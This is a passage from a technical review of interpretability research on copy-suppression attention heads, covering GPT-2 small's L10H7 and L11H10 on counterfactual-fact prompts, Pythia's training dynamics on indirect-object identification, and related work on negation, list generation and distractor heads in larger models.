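| "Many people know" | "Many people know" | 2 | 10 | 82 | 2,990 | 3,297 | 15 |
| Plain | "Consider" | 87 | 603 | 2,209 | 6,175 | 3,924 | 13 |
| "Consider" | Plain | 506 | 2,186 | 4,895 | 7,651 | 5,427 | 9 |

With the original prompts, the intact model gave 412 true answers. This number rose to 5,032 at α = 5 and 5,274 at α = 10, and fell to 65 when the two heads read nothing from the false word. It also fell to 70 at α = 100, but there the intervention had disrupted the model so much that it mostly gave neither the true nor the false answer.

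Any large enough change to late attention heads might stop a model from copying, so Campregher and colleagues repeated the scaling on four random selections of heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small. The model mostly kept giving the false answer up to α = 10, and beyond that it sometimes gave neither the false answer nor the true one. The rise to about 5,000 true answers therefore depends on L10H7 and L11H10 in particular.

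Giving the two sentences different grammatical structures had a large effect even without scaling. When the first sentence began with "Consider" and the second was plain, the intact model gave 2,186 true answers, over five times as many as with the original prompts. Scaling then raised this to 7,651. Campregher and colleagues suggest that copying is weaker when the second sentence has a different structure from the first. This fits the table, where prompts with matching structures did best at α = 10 and those with different structures did best at only α = 5.

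Changing the word "Redefine" mattered less. With openings such as "This is true" and "Pretend the following is true", the important heads in GPT-2 small still favoured the same answers, though their strength varied somewhat. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found larger differences after scaling. With α at 5, the share of true answers was 50% for prompts beginning "Validate" and 31% for those beginning "Review".

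### Where the true answers come from

Ortu and colleagues described the contest as one between copying and factual recall. In many of their prompts for GPT-2 small, however, the model could also have copied the true answer. For example, it might have to name the company that makes "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Campregher and colleagues found that the subject contained the answer in 62.3% of these prompts.

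At α = 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 71% of the prompts whose subject contained it, but in only 23% of the rest. In another 45% of the rest, it gave neither the true nor the false answer. Once the heads had made the false answer less likely, GPT-2 small apparently often took the true one from the subject. When the subject didn't contain the true answer, the model had to rely on what it had learned in training and usually failed.

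Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. Only 28.6% of its prompts contained the answer in the subject, and the gap between prompts with and without the hint was much smaller. In the prompts without a hint, scaling raised the model's share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. This is better evidence that suppression can lead a model to output a remembered fact instead of the false one in the prompt, but the gain is much smaller than one would expect from the headline figure of 50%.

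The dataset also includes facts that the model doesn't predict correctly, although Ortu and colleagues meant to exclude them. Dotsinski and colleagues found that, without the false statement, GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true answer in only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. For Pythia-6.9B the figure was 9,137. They made a new set of 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small, keeping only those where the top prediction was the true answer without the false statement and either the true or the false answer with it. On these prompts, scaling to α = 5 still raised the number of true answers from 304 to 2,722, so the bad filtering doesn't explain the effect.

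Dotsinski and colleagues also kept the false statement but replaced the repeated sentence after it with a direct question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" With these prompts, GPT-2 small gave 2,158 true answers and 2,171 false ones without any intervention. The rewording was about as effective as scaling the two heads with the original prompts.

Scaling the heads on these question prompts removed false answers much more reliably than it produced true ones. False answers fell by about 2,000, to 175, while true answers rose by only about 600, to 2,751. The other 1,400 or so prompts ended in answers that were neither true nor false. The reported figure of 94% true answers after scaling leaves these out. As a share of all the prompts, the figure is 64%.

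### When the statement is true

Campregher and colleagues set out two hypotheses about the heads that favour the true answer. The heads may suppress words that the model represents as false, or they may suppress any copying from the prompt, whether the words are true or false. They associate the first hypothesis with Ortu and colleagues. However, Ortu and colleagues didn't test the two explanations against each other, and they noted that their findings agreed with the work on copy suppression.

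Testing the heads on true statements can show whether they suppress falsehoods or copying. Campregher and colleagues replaced every false answer in the prompts with the true one, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is English. The official language of Australia is". They then increased the heads' attention to "English" in the first sentence. This should make little difference if the heads suppress falsehoods, but should make the model less likely to output "English" if they suppress copying.

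The share of true answers fell steadily as α rose. GPT-2 small gave the true answer in under 90% of cases at α = 5, and both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B gave it in under 70% at α = 10. When Pythia-6.9B didn't give the true answer, it mostly continued with "the" or "also", which are grammatical and avoid repeating the word that had just appeared.

GPT-2 small did keep giving the true answers more often than it had given the false ones. With the original prompts, it gave the false answer in fewer than half the cases at α = 5. The true answer has support from both memory and copying, while the false one has support mostly from copying, so the same amount of suppression will more often stop the model from giving the false answer. The difference therefore doesn't require a head that can tell truth from falsehood.

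General damage to the model could explain part of the drop. This seems unlikely to be the main cause in GPT-2 small, because scaling random heads by up to 10 mostly left copying intact. Campregher and colleagues report that control only for GPT-2 small, so the case against general damage is weaker for Pythia-6.9B. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 lowers the logits of repeated tokens even in random sequences, where nothing is true or false, which also supports the copying explanation for that head.

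In *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025) confirmed that a few late heads in GPT-2 largely determine whether the model outputs the true answer or the false one in the prompt. However, they describe the heads favouring the true answer as "copy regulators" that penalise copying of false information and reward copying of true information. This description seems to conflict with a test in which strengthening these heads made the model repeat true statements less often. The heads could still suppress false words more strongly than true ones, which would be a weaker sensitivity to truth. One could test this by measuring how much a head lowers the score of the same word, such as "Indonesian", in a true statement about Indonesia and a false one about Australia, while matching how strongly the model predicts the word before the head acts.

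### Differences between kinds of answer

Suppression can vary with the subject matter even if it does not depend on truth. Campregher and colleagues sorted the prompts by the type of subject and the type of answer, such as a location, a language or an organisation. They measured how much each head's direct effect favoured the false answer over the true one. In GPT-2 small, the type of answer influenced this measure far more than the type of subject did. The main heads' effects varied in strength, but each head favoured the same answer, true or false, in every category.

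Pythia-6.9B was less consistent across categories. L20H18, the head that most favours the true answer overall, had a strong effect when the answer was a location or a language but little effect when it was an organisation. L24H5 favoured the false answer for locations and the true one for languages, with little preference for organisations. Which answer L18H10 favoured also depended on the category.

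The mean difference between each head's direct effects on the two answers, over the whole dataset, was 0.00 for L18H10 and 0.03 for L24H5, so an experimenter looking for the strongest heads would probably skip both. But L24H5 had a substantial effect on individual prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.78.

These heads may not really be switching between truth and falsehood. The words that L24H5's weights write most strongly relate mainly to English-speaking Commonwealth countries. Perhaps the head raises the logits of some of these words wherever they fit, and they happen to be true answers more often in one category than in another. The measurements don't settle this, because they record only the difference between the two logits.

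Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialised as models grow. They compared only two models, from different families, and say that a proper test would need models of several sizes from one family.

Dotsinski and colleagues found that results in GPT-2 small also varied by topic. After scaling, true answers outnumbered false ones only for vehicles, computers, and internet and telecom. In the vehicle and computer prompts, the question is usually who makes a product whose name includes the company, so hints in the subject may partly explain the apparent effect of topic. The same study found no comparably powerful heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, or switching off the one that most favoured the false answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

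A head's effect can also reverse when the topic stays the same and only the form of the false claim changes. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested Gemma-2b on world capitals, using prompts that contained either one false sentence or a coherent false paragraph. Setting head L9H3 to zero raised the probability of the false answer stated in the prompt by 0.13 after a sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after a paragraph. Of the four heads whose removal most increased that probability after a sentence, two had the opposite effect after a paragraph. Labels such as "memory head" and "context head" may therefore describe a head's effect on one kind of prompt rather than a fixed role.

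### Which answer suppression favours

In these experiments, L10H7 and L11H10 suppress whichever answer the model is copying from the prompt. If the prompt states a falsehood, the model can output the true answer if it learned it in training or can copy it from elsewhere in the prompt, as with "Honda" in "Honda Aviator". If neither source is strong enough, the model outputs an unrelated word.

In intact GPT-2 small, the two heads rarely decide which answer the model gives. With the original prompts, restoring their normal attention to the false word raised the number of true answers from 65 to 412, a gain of about 3.5 percentage points. When the first sentence began with "Consider" and the second was plain, the gain was 1,680 answers, or nearly 17 points. The heads matter more when copying is weaker and the two answers are closer together. The much larger numbers at α = 5 and above show the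 effect of stronger suppression than the unmodified model has.

Suppression removes the right answer when the model is copying that answer and its lead is small enough. In the prompts with true statements, copying and memory both supported the right answer, but it still sometimes lost when the researchers strengthened the heads.

The risk should be greater when the prompt corrects an outdated memory. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model that has stored Argentina as football world champions and whose prompt contains the news that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. Only the prompt supports "Spain", so a head that suppresses copying would make this correct answer less likely and the outdated "Argentina" more likely, just as it makes "Indonesian" less likely and "English" more likely.

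## Pythia during training: copying appears before suppression

In the IOI task, GPT-2 small's L10H7 makes the model less likely to output "Mary", the right answer. The main suppressing head in a fully trained Pythia model instead makes the wrong answer, "John", less likely, which helps the model answer correctly. Early in training, this head does almost nothing, while other heads already copy "John", and the model prefers "John" to "Mary".

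Dahiya and Blondin traced this reversal in *Copying Before Suppression*. Pythia suits this because its developers released 154 checkpoints of each model, from before training to the final step, 143,000. The main experiments use the models with 160M, 410M and 1B parameters. Accuracy here means the share of prompts in which "Mary" gets a higher logit than "John", so guessing would give 0.5.

Pythia-160M did worst at step 2,000, when its accuracy was 0.317 and its logit difference averaged −0.753, or odds of about two to one in favour of "John". By the end of training the logit difference was +3.790, or about 44 to one in favour of "Mary". The model's loss on a fixed sample of text still fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000, so anyone watching only the loss would have missed the error.

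However, the early model rarely output "John". At the low point, "John" had an average probability of 2.4% and the correct answer, "Mary", had 1.2%. Neither name was the top prediction in 98.67% of prompts.

The wrong order also appeared in other training runs. Accuracy fell below 0.5 in all nine additional 160M runs with a different random seed, data order or set of initial weights. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording, the original model's accuracy was 0.029.

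### The heads that copy the wrong name

To find the heads responsible, Dahiya and Blondin took the model at the low point and replaced each head's output in turn. They kept a head if replacing it raised both the probability of "Mary" and that name's lead over the stronger of two rivals, "John" and an unrelated name not in the prompt. This left 21 of 144 heads at 160M, 17 of 384 at 410M and 22 of 128 at 1B. They then fixed these lists and measured the heads' joint effect on prompts with new names and sentence templates, because the heads might have looked harmful only due to quirks in the prompts used to choose them.

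The researchers replaced each head's output at the last token with its average over many prompts in which no name occurred twice, with each pair of names in both orders. This average keeps what the head generally writes on such sentences but doesn't favour any one name. If they had instead used the heads' output from a prompt about Alice, it might have raised "Alice", and the result would have mixed that increase with the loss of "John".

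Replacing the selected heads' outputs with these averages raised the logit difference by 0.804 at 160M, 0.285 at 410M and 0.381 at 1B. At 160M the gain is about as large as "John"'s lead on the main prompts. At the two larger sizes it is clearly smaller than that lead, so these heads probably explain only part of the error there. "Mary"'s lead over the stronger of its two rivals also rose at all three sizes, but at 1B the uncertainty interval included zero.

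In the 160M model, the researchers also tested 200 other sets of 21 heads, matched to the selected set on where they attend and how strongly they write towards the repeated name. None changed the logit difference by more than 0.06, while the selected set raised it by 1.092 on the same prompts. In a separately trained 160M model, the best of the matched sets had almost as large an effect as the selected set.

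A head could favour "John" without copying it, for example by making "Mary" less likely. The researchers therefore changed what the selected heads read at the first "John", replacing their value vectors there with those from a prompt that had the other name in that position. They left the second "John" and the rest of the computation alone. If the heads copy the name they read, they should then favour the other name.

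At every size, the logit of the repeated name fell and that of the substituted name rose. The changes were −2.025 and +2.257 at 160M, −0.732 and +0.754 at 410M, and −0.364 and +0.417 at 1B. This is good evidence that the selected heads together carry the identity of the name, but it doesn't show that each of the 21 heads does.

Some of these heads later became useful. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had already studied the IOI task throughout Pythia's training in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). Two of the name mover heads they identified in the finished 160M model, L8H2 and L10H7, are among the 21 that did harm at step 2,000. (This L10H7 is unrelated to the GPT-2 small head of the same number.) A head that copies whichever name it attends to would do harm while it attends to "John" and help once other heads direct its attention to "Mary". Another of the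 21, L4H6, began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training, close to the low point, and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion.

### The suppressing head develops later

For the suppressing side, Dahiya and Blondin started from the finished models. They replaced each head's output with its average and picked the head whose replacement reduced the logit difference most. This gave L8H9 at 160M, L12H12 at 410M and L11H0 at 1B. They then looked at the same heads in earlier checkpoints. For L8H9, they measured the attention from the last token to the second "John" and the direct effect on the logit of "John":

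| Training step | Attention to second "John" | Direct effect on "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (low point) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head was almost inactive when the model was most wrong, but a thousand steps later it gave most of its attention to "John". Between steps 3,000 and 5,000, its attention fell somewhat while its direct effect more than tripled. Apparently the head learned where to attend before it had finished learning what to write. The heads in the 410M and 1B models were also nearly inactive when those models were most wrong, and strongly active by the end.

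The most direct evidence that copying appears before suppression comes from the separately trained 160M model, which has checkpoints every 50 steps around the low point. The comparison so far uses different measurements for copying and suppression, but in this model the researchers applied the same intervention to a fixed set of copying heads and a fixed set of 15 suppressing heads. The copying heads were reliably harmful by step 1,800, while the suppressing heads were not reliably helpful until step 6,000.

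Tigges and colleagues reported that name mover and copy suppression heads emerge on the same timescale, which is compatible with copying appearing first. The period they give for name movers, 2 to 8 billion tokens, corresponds to roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000, which includes the whole dip and the start of the recovery.

Choosing heads in the finished model and tracing them back through training can also miss heads that suppressed "John" early and then stopped. Such turnover is common among induction heads, at least. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) identified induction heads separately at each checkpoint in three models of about a billion parameters, and the set found when these heads first formed overlapped the final set by only about a third. The result for L8H9 therefore shows only when that head began suppressing "John". If other heads suppressed "John" earlier, they were too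 weak to stop the model from preferring it.

### Removing the head and transplanting it

Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average in the finished model reduced the logit difference by about half or more at all three sizes. "Mary" still scored higher than "John" in 78% of prompts at 160M, 90% at 410M and 99% at 1B. Other components evidently also support "Mary", and the replacement doesn't bring back the early error. The researchers chose this head because replacing its output caused the largest drop, so the size of the drop doesn't independently confirm its role.

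The transplant is a separate test. Dahiya and Blondin copied the finished head's query, key, value and output weights into the same head of the low-point model and left everything else unchanged. They then ran the early model normally, so the head had to work with the early model's own residual stream. They measured how much of the distance to the finished model this covered:

share of gap closed = (LD_transplant − LD_early) / (LD_end − LD_early)

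LD is the average logit difference. At 160M the share is (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753), or 35.3%.

| Average logit difference | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Low point with transplanted head | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| End of training | +3.790 | +3.093 | +3.226 |
| End of training without the head | +1.131 | +1.337 | +1.634 |
| Share of gap closed by transplant | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

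Transplanting one head's mature weights into each early model made it prefer "Mary" on average and raised accuracy to 0.687, 0.893 and 0.810. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together closed no more than 10.7% of the gap at any size, so importing mature weights doesn't help in general. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 in the 160M model raised accuracy only from 0.317 to 0.363, so the early head was not simply too weak.

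At 410M, the researchers also transplanted the eight heads that most strongly write the right name, which raised the share to 88.1%. Nine heads can therefore reproduce most of the recovery at that size, and the suppressing head contributes the largest part.

The transplant also implies that the early model already contained information the mature head could use to find "John". *Detection Without Suppression*, an abstract on the same dip, reports a similar finding. A simple classifier could tell from the residual stream at the second "John" whether the name had occurred before, with 99% accuracy. But the classifier also reached about 89% on a model with random weights, so the 99% is weaker evidence than it looks. The transplant is better evidence because it changes the model's own answer.

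### What triggers the suppressing head

L8H9 attends to "John" and lowers its logit. Copy suppression, as McDougall and colleagues define it, also requires that earlier components predict "John" and that this prediction causes the head to attend to the name. Dahiya and Blondin's experiments don't establish this. L8H9 might instead respond to the name occurring twice, whether or not earlier components predict it.

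One of their experiments comes close. In the fully trained 160M model, they replaced the output of the first MLP layer with its output on a prompt without a repeated name, and L8H9's attention to the second "John" fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Almost all of this effect passed through components between the MLP and the head. Both explanations predict the drop, because removing signs of repetition could also weaken the prediction of "John". A better test would remove only the prediction of "John" from L8H9's input and check whether its attention falls. Of the 21 early copying heads, 12 are in layers before L8H9 and could supply that prediction. The other nine are in the same layer or later, so their output can't reach L8H9.

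Tigges and colleagues call such heads in Pythia copy suppression heads. They explain that the model already strongly predicts both names when the heads act, and that the heads lower the prediction of the name that occurs more often. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) list L8H9 as a copy suppression head, using that study's label. The criterion was lenient, because a head qualified if copy suppression explained more than 10% of its effect. The same measure gave 76.9% for L10H7 in GPT-2 small.

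Other labels from the same study are doubtful. The study labelled L2H6 in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that on ordinary text the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

L8H9 may also steer the name mover heads L9H4 and L10H7, which come after it, by turning their attention away from "John". Its direct effect of −6.22 shows that it lowers "John" by itself, but the drop in the logit difference after its removal also includes any steering.

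### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin say they can't explain the order. They suggest that suppression may have no use until something copies, or that the order may come from the training data.

Some small experiments suggest that the training data matters. The researchers trained tiny transformers on three-symbol sequences. In 90% to 98% of the examples, the right answer was to copy the last symbol. In the rest, the first and last symbols were the same and the right answer was the middle one, as if "John" occurred twice and "Mary" once. In all ten runs, accuracy on the rarer examples fell below chance at some point during training.

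In another experiment, which mixed IOI-like sentences with ordinary text, accuracy dipped below 0.5 and then recovered when those sentences made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences. At 30% there was no dip. Training data in which copying is usually right and only rarely wrong is therefore enough to produce the early error, but nobody has shown that Pythia's training data produces it this way. Testing that would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

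### Other models and a factual task

The researchers repeated parts of the work on two GPT-2 models that a Stanford group had trained independently. At step 1,500, both preferred "John". Replacing the first MLP layer's output with its output on a prompt without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 1.123 in one model and 1.472 in the other. Doing the same to the head that would later become the main suppressor changed it by about −0.002 in both. By the end of training, replacing that head's output lowered the logit difference by 1.928 and 1.506. Suppression therefore appears late in these models too, although the two use different heads for it. The evidence for early copying is weaker than in Pythia, because it shows that an early response to repetition lowers the logit difference but doesn't identify heads that copy "John".

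The result for OLMo-1B, from a third model family, is narrower still. At an early checkpoint, its accuracy was 0.437. Replacing the residual stream at the second "John" with its value from a prompt that had another name in that position raised the logit difference by 0.0448, about a fifth of the lead that "John" had. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 5.137. Information at that position went from slightly harmful to essential, but the experiment doesn't identify any copying or suppressing heads.

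Suppression also appeared late in training on a factual task. Each prompt stated the capitals of two countries, then asked for the first one again. The model favored the right capital over the other in 0.567 of prompts at step 512, 0.083 at step 3,000 and 0.917 at the end of training. The finished model's main suppressing head had almost no effect at step 3,000, but by the end of training, replacing it reduced the right capital's lead from 1.970 to 0.640. The researchers didn't test for copying heads on this task, so the early preference for the wrong capital may have another cause.

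## Suppression and distraction in larger models

Earlier experiments found little evidence of suppression in models much larger than GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found only weak suppressing heads in Llama-2, and Dotsinski and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1 8B as powerful as those in GPT-2 small. Two later studies report suppression on negated questions and lists without repeats, tasks where a model has to avoid an obvious answer. Neither study shows a single head that does what L10H7 does.

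### Negated questions

A model that knows the capital of Spain often answers "Madrid" even when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight models on pairs of questions that differed only by a negation such as "not" or "never". When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. When models changed their answer, they usually gave another of the same kind, such as a different city.

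The researchers could examine the internals of only the open models. They concentrated on Gemma 3-12B and, to find the mechanism, on cases where it had successfully changed its answer. The effect of the negation reached the final position mostly through words like "the capital of", which specify the kind of answer. By layer 22, the negation had shifted the residual stream at the final position in a similar direction for all questions. Subtracting the average shift around layer 25 restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Since the shift is similar for questions with different answers, it probably carries a general signal of negation rather than a particular replacement answer such as "Paris".

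Yoon and colleagues then ranked the later heads by how much negation changed their attention. L31H13, one of the heads near the top, attends to "Spain" in the plain question and makes "Madrid" more likely. Under negation, its attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% in the cases where the model changed its answer. When they restored the information such heads normally read from those words, the original answer became more likely again.

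Yoon and colleagues describe this as suppressing the original answer, but their evidence shows L31H13 raising "Madrid" by less rather than lowering it. The change resembles steering in the IOI task, where S-inhibition heads turn a name mover's attention away from "John". Strict copy suppression isn't possible with a question like this one, because "Madrid" doesn't appear in the prompt, so no head can attend back to it. Some of the other questions came with documents that could contain the answer. Yoon and colleagues also cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which components involved in negation do reduce support for the negated concept, but on a narrower set of prompts.

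Other components supply the replacement. Some heads attend more to "the capital of" and raise the scores of many cities at once, while certain MLP neurons raise the scores of particular cities. Resetting the selected heads or neurons to the values they had on the plain question changed the model's preference more than resetting matched random components did.

The heads that support the original answer have little influence on the model's errors. When Gemma wrongly repeated its answer, L31H13's attention to words like "Spain" had still fallen, from 38.1% to 17.2%. Removing everything the selected heads read from those words changed only 5% of the repeated answers. Doubling the change in the selected neurons changed 41%, and doing both changed 42%. The model usually still output "Madrid" without the heads' support for it, so most of the support must come from elsewhere.

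The neurons also tend to raise the same few favourite answers, whatever the original answer was. If the favourite is "Paris" and the question is about France, they raise the one city the model should avoid. In one comparison, Gemma changed its answer in 53.2% of cases when its favourite differed from the original answer, but in only 34.2% when they matched. A mechanism that identified and excluded the original answer shouldn't have this weakness.

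### Lists without repeats

Lists are closer to the conditions in which L10H7 acts, because the words to avoid are already in the text. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. After "1. Beijing 2. Shanghai 3.", for example, the model must name a Chinese city other than the first two. Yan and Jia analysed only the lists in which all three answers were correct, which numbered nearly 3,000 across the two models.

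Yan and Jia found that when a model lists cities in China, it promotes every city it associates with the country and then lowers the scores of the ones it has already listed. A model could also avoid repeats by steering attention so that it never promotes "Beijing" again after listing it.

They measured what attention to a particular word contributes to each logit. For each layer, they took the part of the heads' output that comes from that word, summed it over all the heads and applied the unembedding. The result is the amount by which that layer's attention to "Beijing", for example, raises or lowers each city's logit.

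In the middle layers, attention mainly brings the name of the country to the final position. The MLPs then raise all three cities, including those already in the list. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to "Beijing" lowers "Beijing". The late MLPs lower it further. This depends on attention, since the MLPs lowered the earlier answers less when the researchers cut the final position's attention to them. Similarly, in "All's fair in love and", L10H7 lowers "love" after earlier layers have raised it.

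These measurements add up all the heads in a layer, so they don't identify a suppressing head. A total of −1 could come from one head at −1, from ten heads at −0.1 each, or from one head at −3 with the other heads in the layer adding +2. The same late layers also raise answers. From layer 28 on, the final position's attention to itself raises all three cities, with the largest increase for the city the model is about to name. Whether a late layer raises or lowers a city therefore depends partly on which position its heads attend to. The two effects could come from the same head or from different heads.

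McDougall and colleagues suspected that suppression in larger models is spread over many heads. If so, a search for one strong negative head would miss it. Dotsinski and colleagues' weak result in Llama 3.1 8B therefore doesn't rule out substantial total suppression. But a negative total for a layer isn't evidence that it contains a head dedicated to suppression.

It is also unclear how much the lowering affects the model's choice. Yan and Jia added noise to the earlier answers in the prompt, then restored selected internal values. This changed the probability of the model's next answer by around 0.55 at most, so the earlier answers clearly matter. But the MLPs also use the earlier answers to promote new ones, so the noise disrupts both promotion and suppression. A cleaner test would remove only the late lowering of "Beijing" and check whether the model then repeats "Beijing".

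Yan and Jia found what looks like self-repair. When they cut the final position's attention to itself, which normally promotes the answers, the MLPs in the last layers promoted the answers more than before. Yan and Jia suggest that these MLPs may be compensating. If so, the backup here is in the MLPs, whereas in the IOI task other attention heads take over.

### Heads that raise distracting words

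Suppression could be especially useful when a prompt contains a distracting fact, because the model is then copying a word that doesn't answer the question. Research on distraction has mostly looked for the heads that promote such words. Niu and colleagues searched for these heads in Llama-3.1-8B by giving each of its 1,024 heads an on/off switch. They trained the switches to widen the right answer's lead over the distracting word, with a penalty for each head turned off. For questions about capital cities, the search turned off 36 heads.

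The table shows the averages on test prompts, where the distractor is a sentence about another country's capital.

| | All heads on, no distractor | All heads on, with distractor | 36 heads off, no distractor | 36 heads off, with distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of wrong city | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Logit of right city | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Lead of right city | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
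| Rank of wrong city | 1,757 | 37.5 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

The distractor raised the wrong city's logit by 4.24 in the intact model but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads turned off. The right city ranked first in all four conditions, so on these prompts the heads affected how close the wrong city came to the right one but not the top answer.

The heads evidently help to raise the rank of words related to the distracting sentence, as well as words copied from it. In one example, the prompt stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. Turning the heads off moved "Moscow" from fourth place to 68th, and "Berlin", which wasn't in the prompt, from second to 53rd.

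Removing the heads can also do much more than undo the distraction. For questions about the colour of a fruit's inside, the right colour led by about 2.4 logits without a distractor and by 1.0 with one. With 56 heads removed, it led by 11.2. The search selects for any change that widens the lead, whether or not it relates to the distracting sentence, so part of this gain probably comes from disrupting other support for the wrong colour.

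The same search is unsuited to finding suppressing heads. Turning off a head that lowers "Tokyo" would raise "Tokyo", so the search would tend to leave that head on. The rise of 4.24 logits is therefore the net effect after any suppression. Niu and colleagues didn't test whether removing the copying heads also removed suppression that those heads had triggered.

The paper mentions backup heads as a possible reason why repeated searches gave different results. Five further searches on the capitals selected between 60 and 96 heads each. Any two selections shared 32% to 55% of their combined heads, compared with the 3% to 5% expected by chance. If several heads can do the same job, different searches might well pick different ones, but a noisy search would produce the same pattern.

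### Whether the heads serve one relation or many

Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each kind of relation, such as capitals or currencies, and concluded that the heads are relation-specific. Two follow-up studies in 2026 found a large overlap between the sets for different relations.

Zheng and Shi compared sets of 80 heads, also in Llama-3.1-8B. They zeroed each set and measured how much of the right answer's lost lead came back. A value above 100% means the lead ended up larger than it was without the distractor.

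| Heads set to zero | Share of the lost lead recovered |
|---|---|
| Shared set, from a search on all relations together | 146% |
| Set from a search on the tested relation alone | 140% |
| Heads that most often appear in the single-relation sets | 135% |
| Heads that rarely appear in them | 8% |
| Random heads | −9% |
| Random heads from the same layers | −32% |

Of the 80 shared heads, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation set, so the different lists Niu and colleagues found are probably, in large part, different selections from one common group. The relation still matters somewhat, since a set found on one relation worked best on that relation, less well on related ones and worst on unrelated ones. The main findings also held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

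The values above 100% raise the same doubt as the fruit colours. Zheng and Shi therefore also tried a milder intervention on 100 prompts, replacing the shared heads' outputs at the final position with the outputs those heads gave for the same question without the distractor. This lowered the wrong answer's logit, raised the right answer's, and recovered 60% of the lost lead. The same replacement in rarely selected heads recovered 6.5%. The 60% is probably a better estimate of how much of the distraction passes through the shared heads at the final position, because the replacement keeps whatever they contribute when there is no distractor.

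Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied how models repeat whole sentences from the prompt. Putting "Paris is part of France." before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" makes the model more likely to produce that sentence as its answer. Across six models with seven to nine billion parameters, the average log-probability per token of such sentences rose by 2.02, making each token about 7.5 times as likely on average. Turning off the attention heads identified for the relation being tested reduced the increase to 0.05, while turning off random heads left it at 2.01.

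Liu and Chu also tested a set of shared heads, which at least 8 of their 16 single-relation searches had selected. Turning these off reduced the increase to 1.11, or about three times per token. The shared heads account for roughly half of the effect in this study, whereas Zheng and Shi's shared set did at least as well as the single-relation ones. The size of the shared sets may explain part of this difference, since Liu and Chu's contained 2% to 4% of all heads and Zheng and Shi's nearly 8%. The measures also differ, since a sentence's probability depends on words like "is part of" as well as on the name.

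In Liu and Chu's tests, adding a true sentence about another subject to the prompt lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 44.7%. Adding a false sentence about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France", lowered it to 22.4%. The accuracy of the instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people use in a chatbot, fell less, from 79.2% to 73.0% with the true sentence and to 55.3% with the false one.

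The tendency to repeat a sentence generally declined with model size. In a test with statements of opinion, the increase in log-probability per token fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Either stronger suppression or weaker copying in larger models would produce this trend.

Neither follow-up set out to test whether later heads suppress the distracting word or replace the removed heads, but one of Zheng and Shi's results bears indirectly on replacement. It concerns extra heads that matter for a family of related relations but aren't in the shared set. In a regression that allowed for interactions, removing these extra heads raised the right answer's lead by 0.74 logits with the shared heads on and by 1.16 with them off. Backup heads would produce this pattern, because they contribute more once the main heads are gone. But including the interactions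 raised the share of variance explained only from 57.2% to 57.8%, and Zheng and Shi treat the effects as approximately additive.

### Making a model copy or recall

Removing heads is one way to reduce copying. *To Copy or Not to Copy* describes another, which changes the residual stream directly:

h ← h + α · v

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen token and layer. The researchers computed v from prompts whose context contained a false answer. In some prompts the context was irrelevant to the question, and in others it stated the false answer outright. v is the average residual stream for the first group minus the average for the second. Adding v should make the model treat the context as irrelevant and recall the answer from training, and subtracting it should make the model copy from the context.

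In Gemma2-2B, an α of −3 was enough to induce copying, and the intervention worked at the subject, the false answer or the last token. Restoring recall required an α of 30 and worked only at the false answer, where it also made the model's text less fluent. When recall was restored, later layers attended less to the false answer and more to the subject of the question. This again looks like steering, because the intervention made the model read less from the false answer, and the experiment doesn't show any later head lowering that answer's logit.

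The title's claim that copying is easier to induce than recall refers to the strength of the intervention and its side effects, not to how often copying succeeded. On one set of questions, recall reached 66% at its best layer and copying only 34%. The prompt also told the model to copy the answer from the context if it was there, which would make copying the default, and the tests of recall and copying used differently worded contexts. The tenfold difference in α therefore doesn't measure how much weaker suppression is than copying, although the difficulty of restoring recall would fit a model whose own suppression is weak.

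### Questions with several retrieved passages

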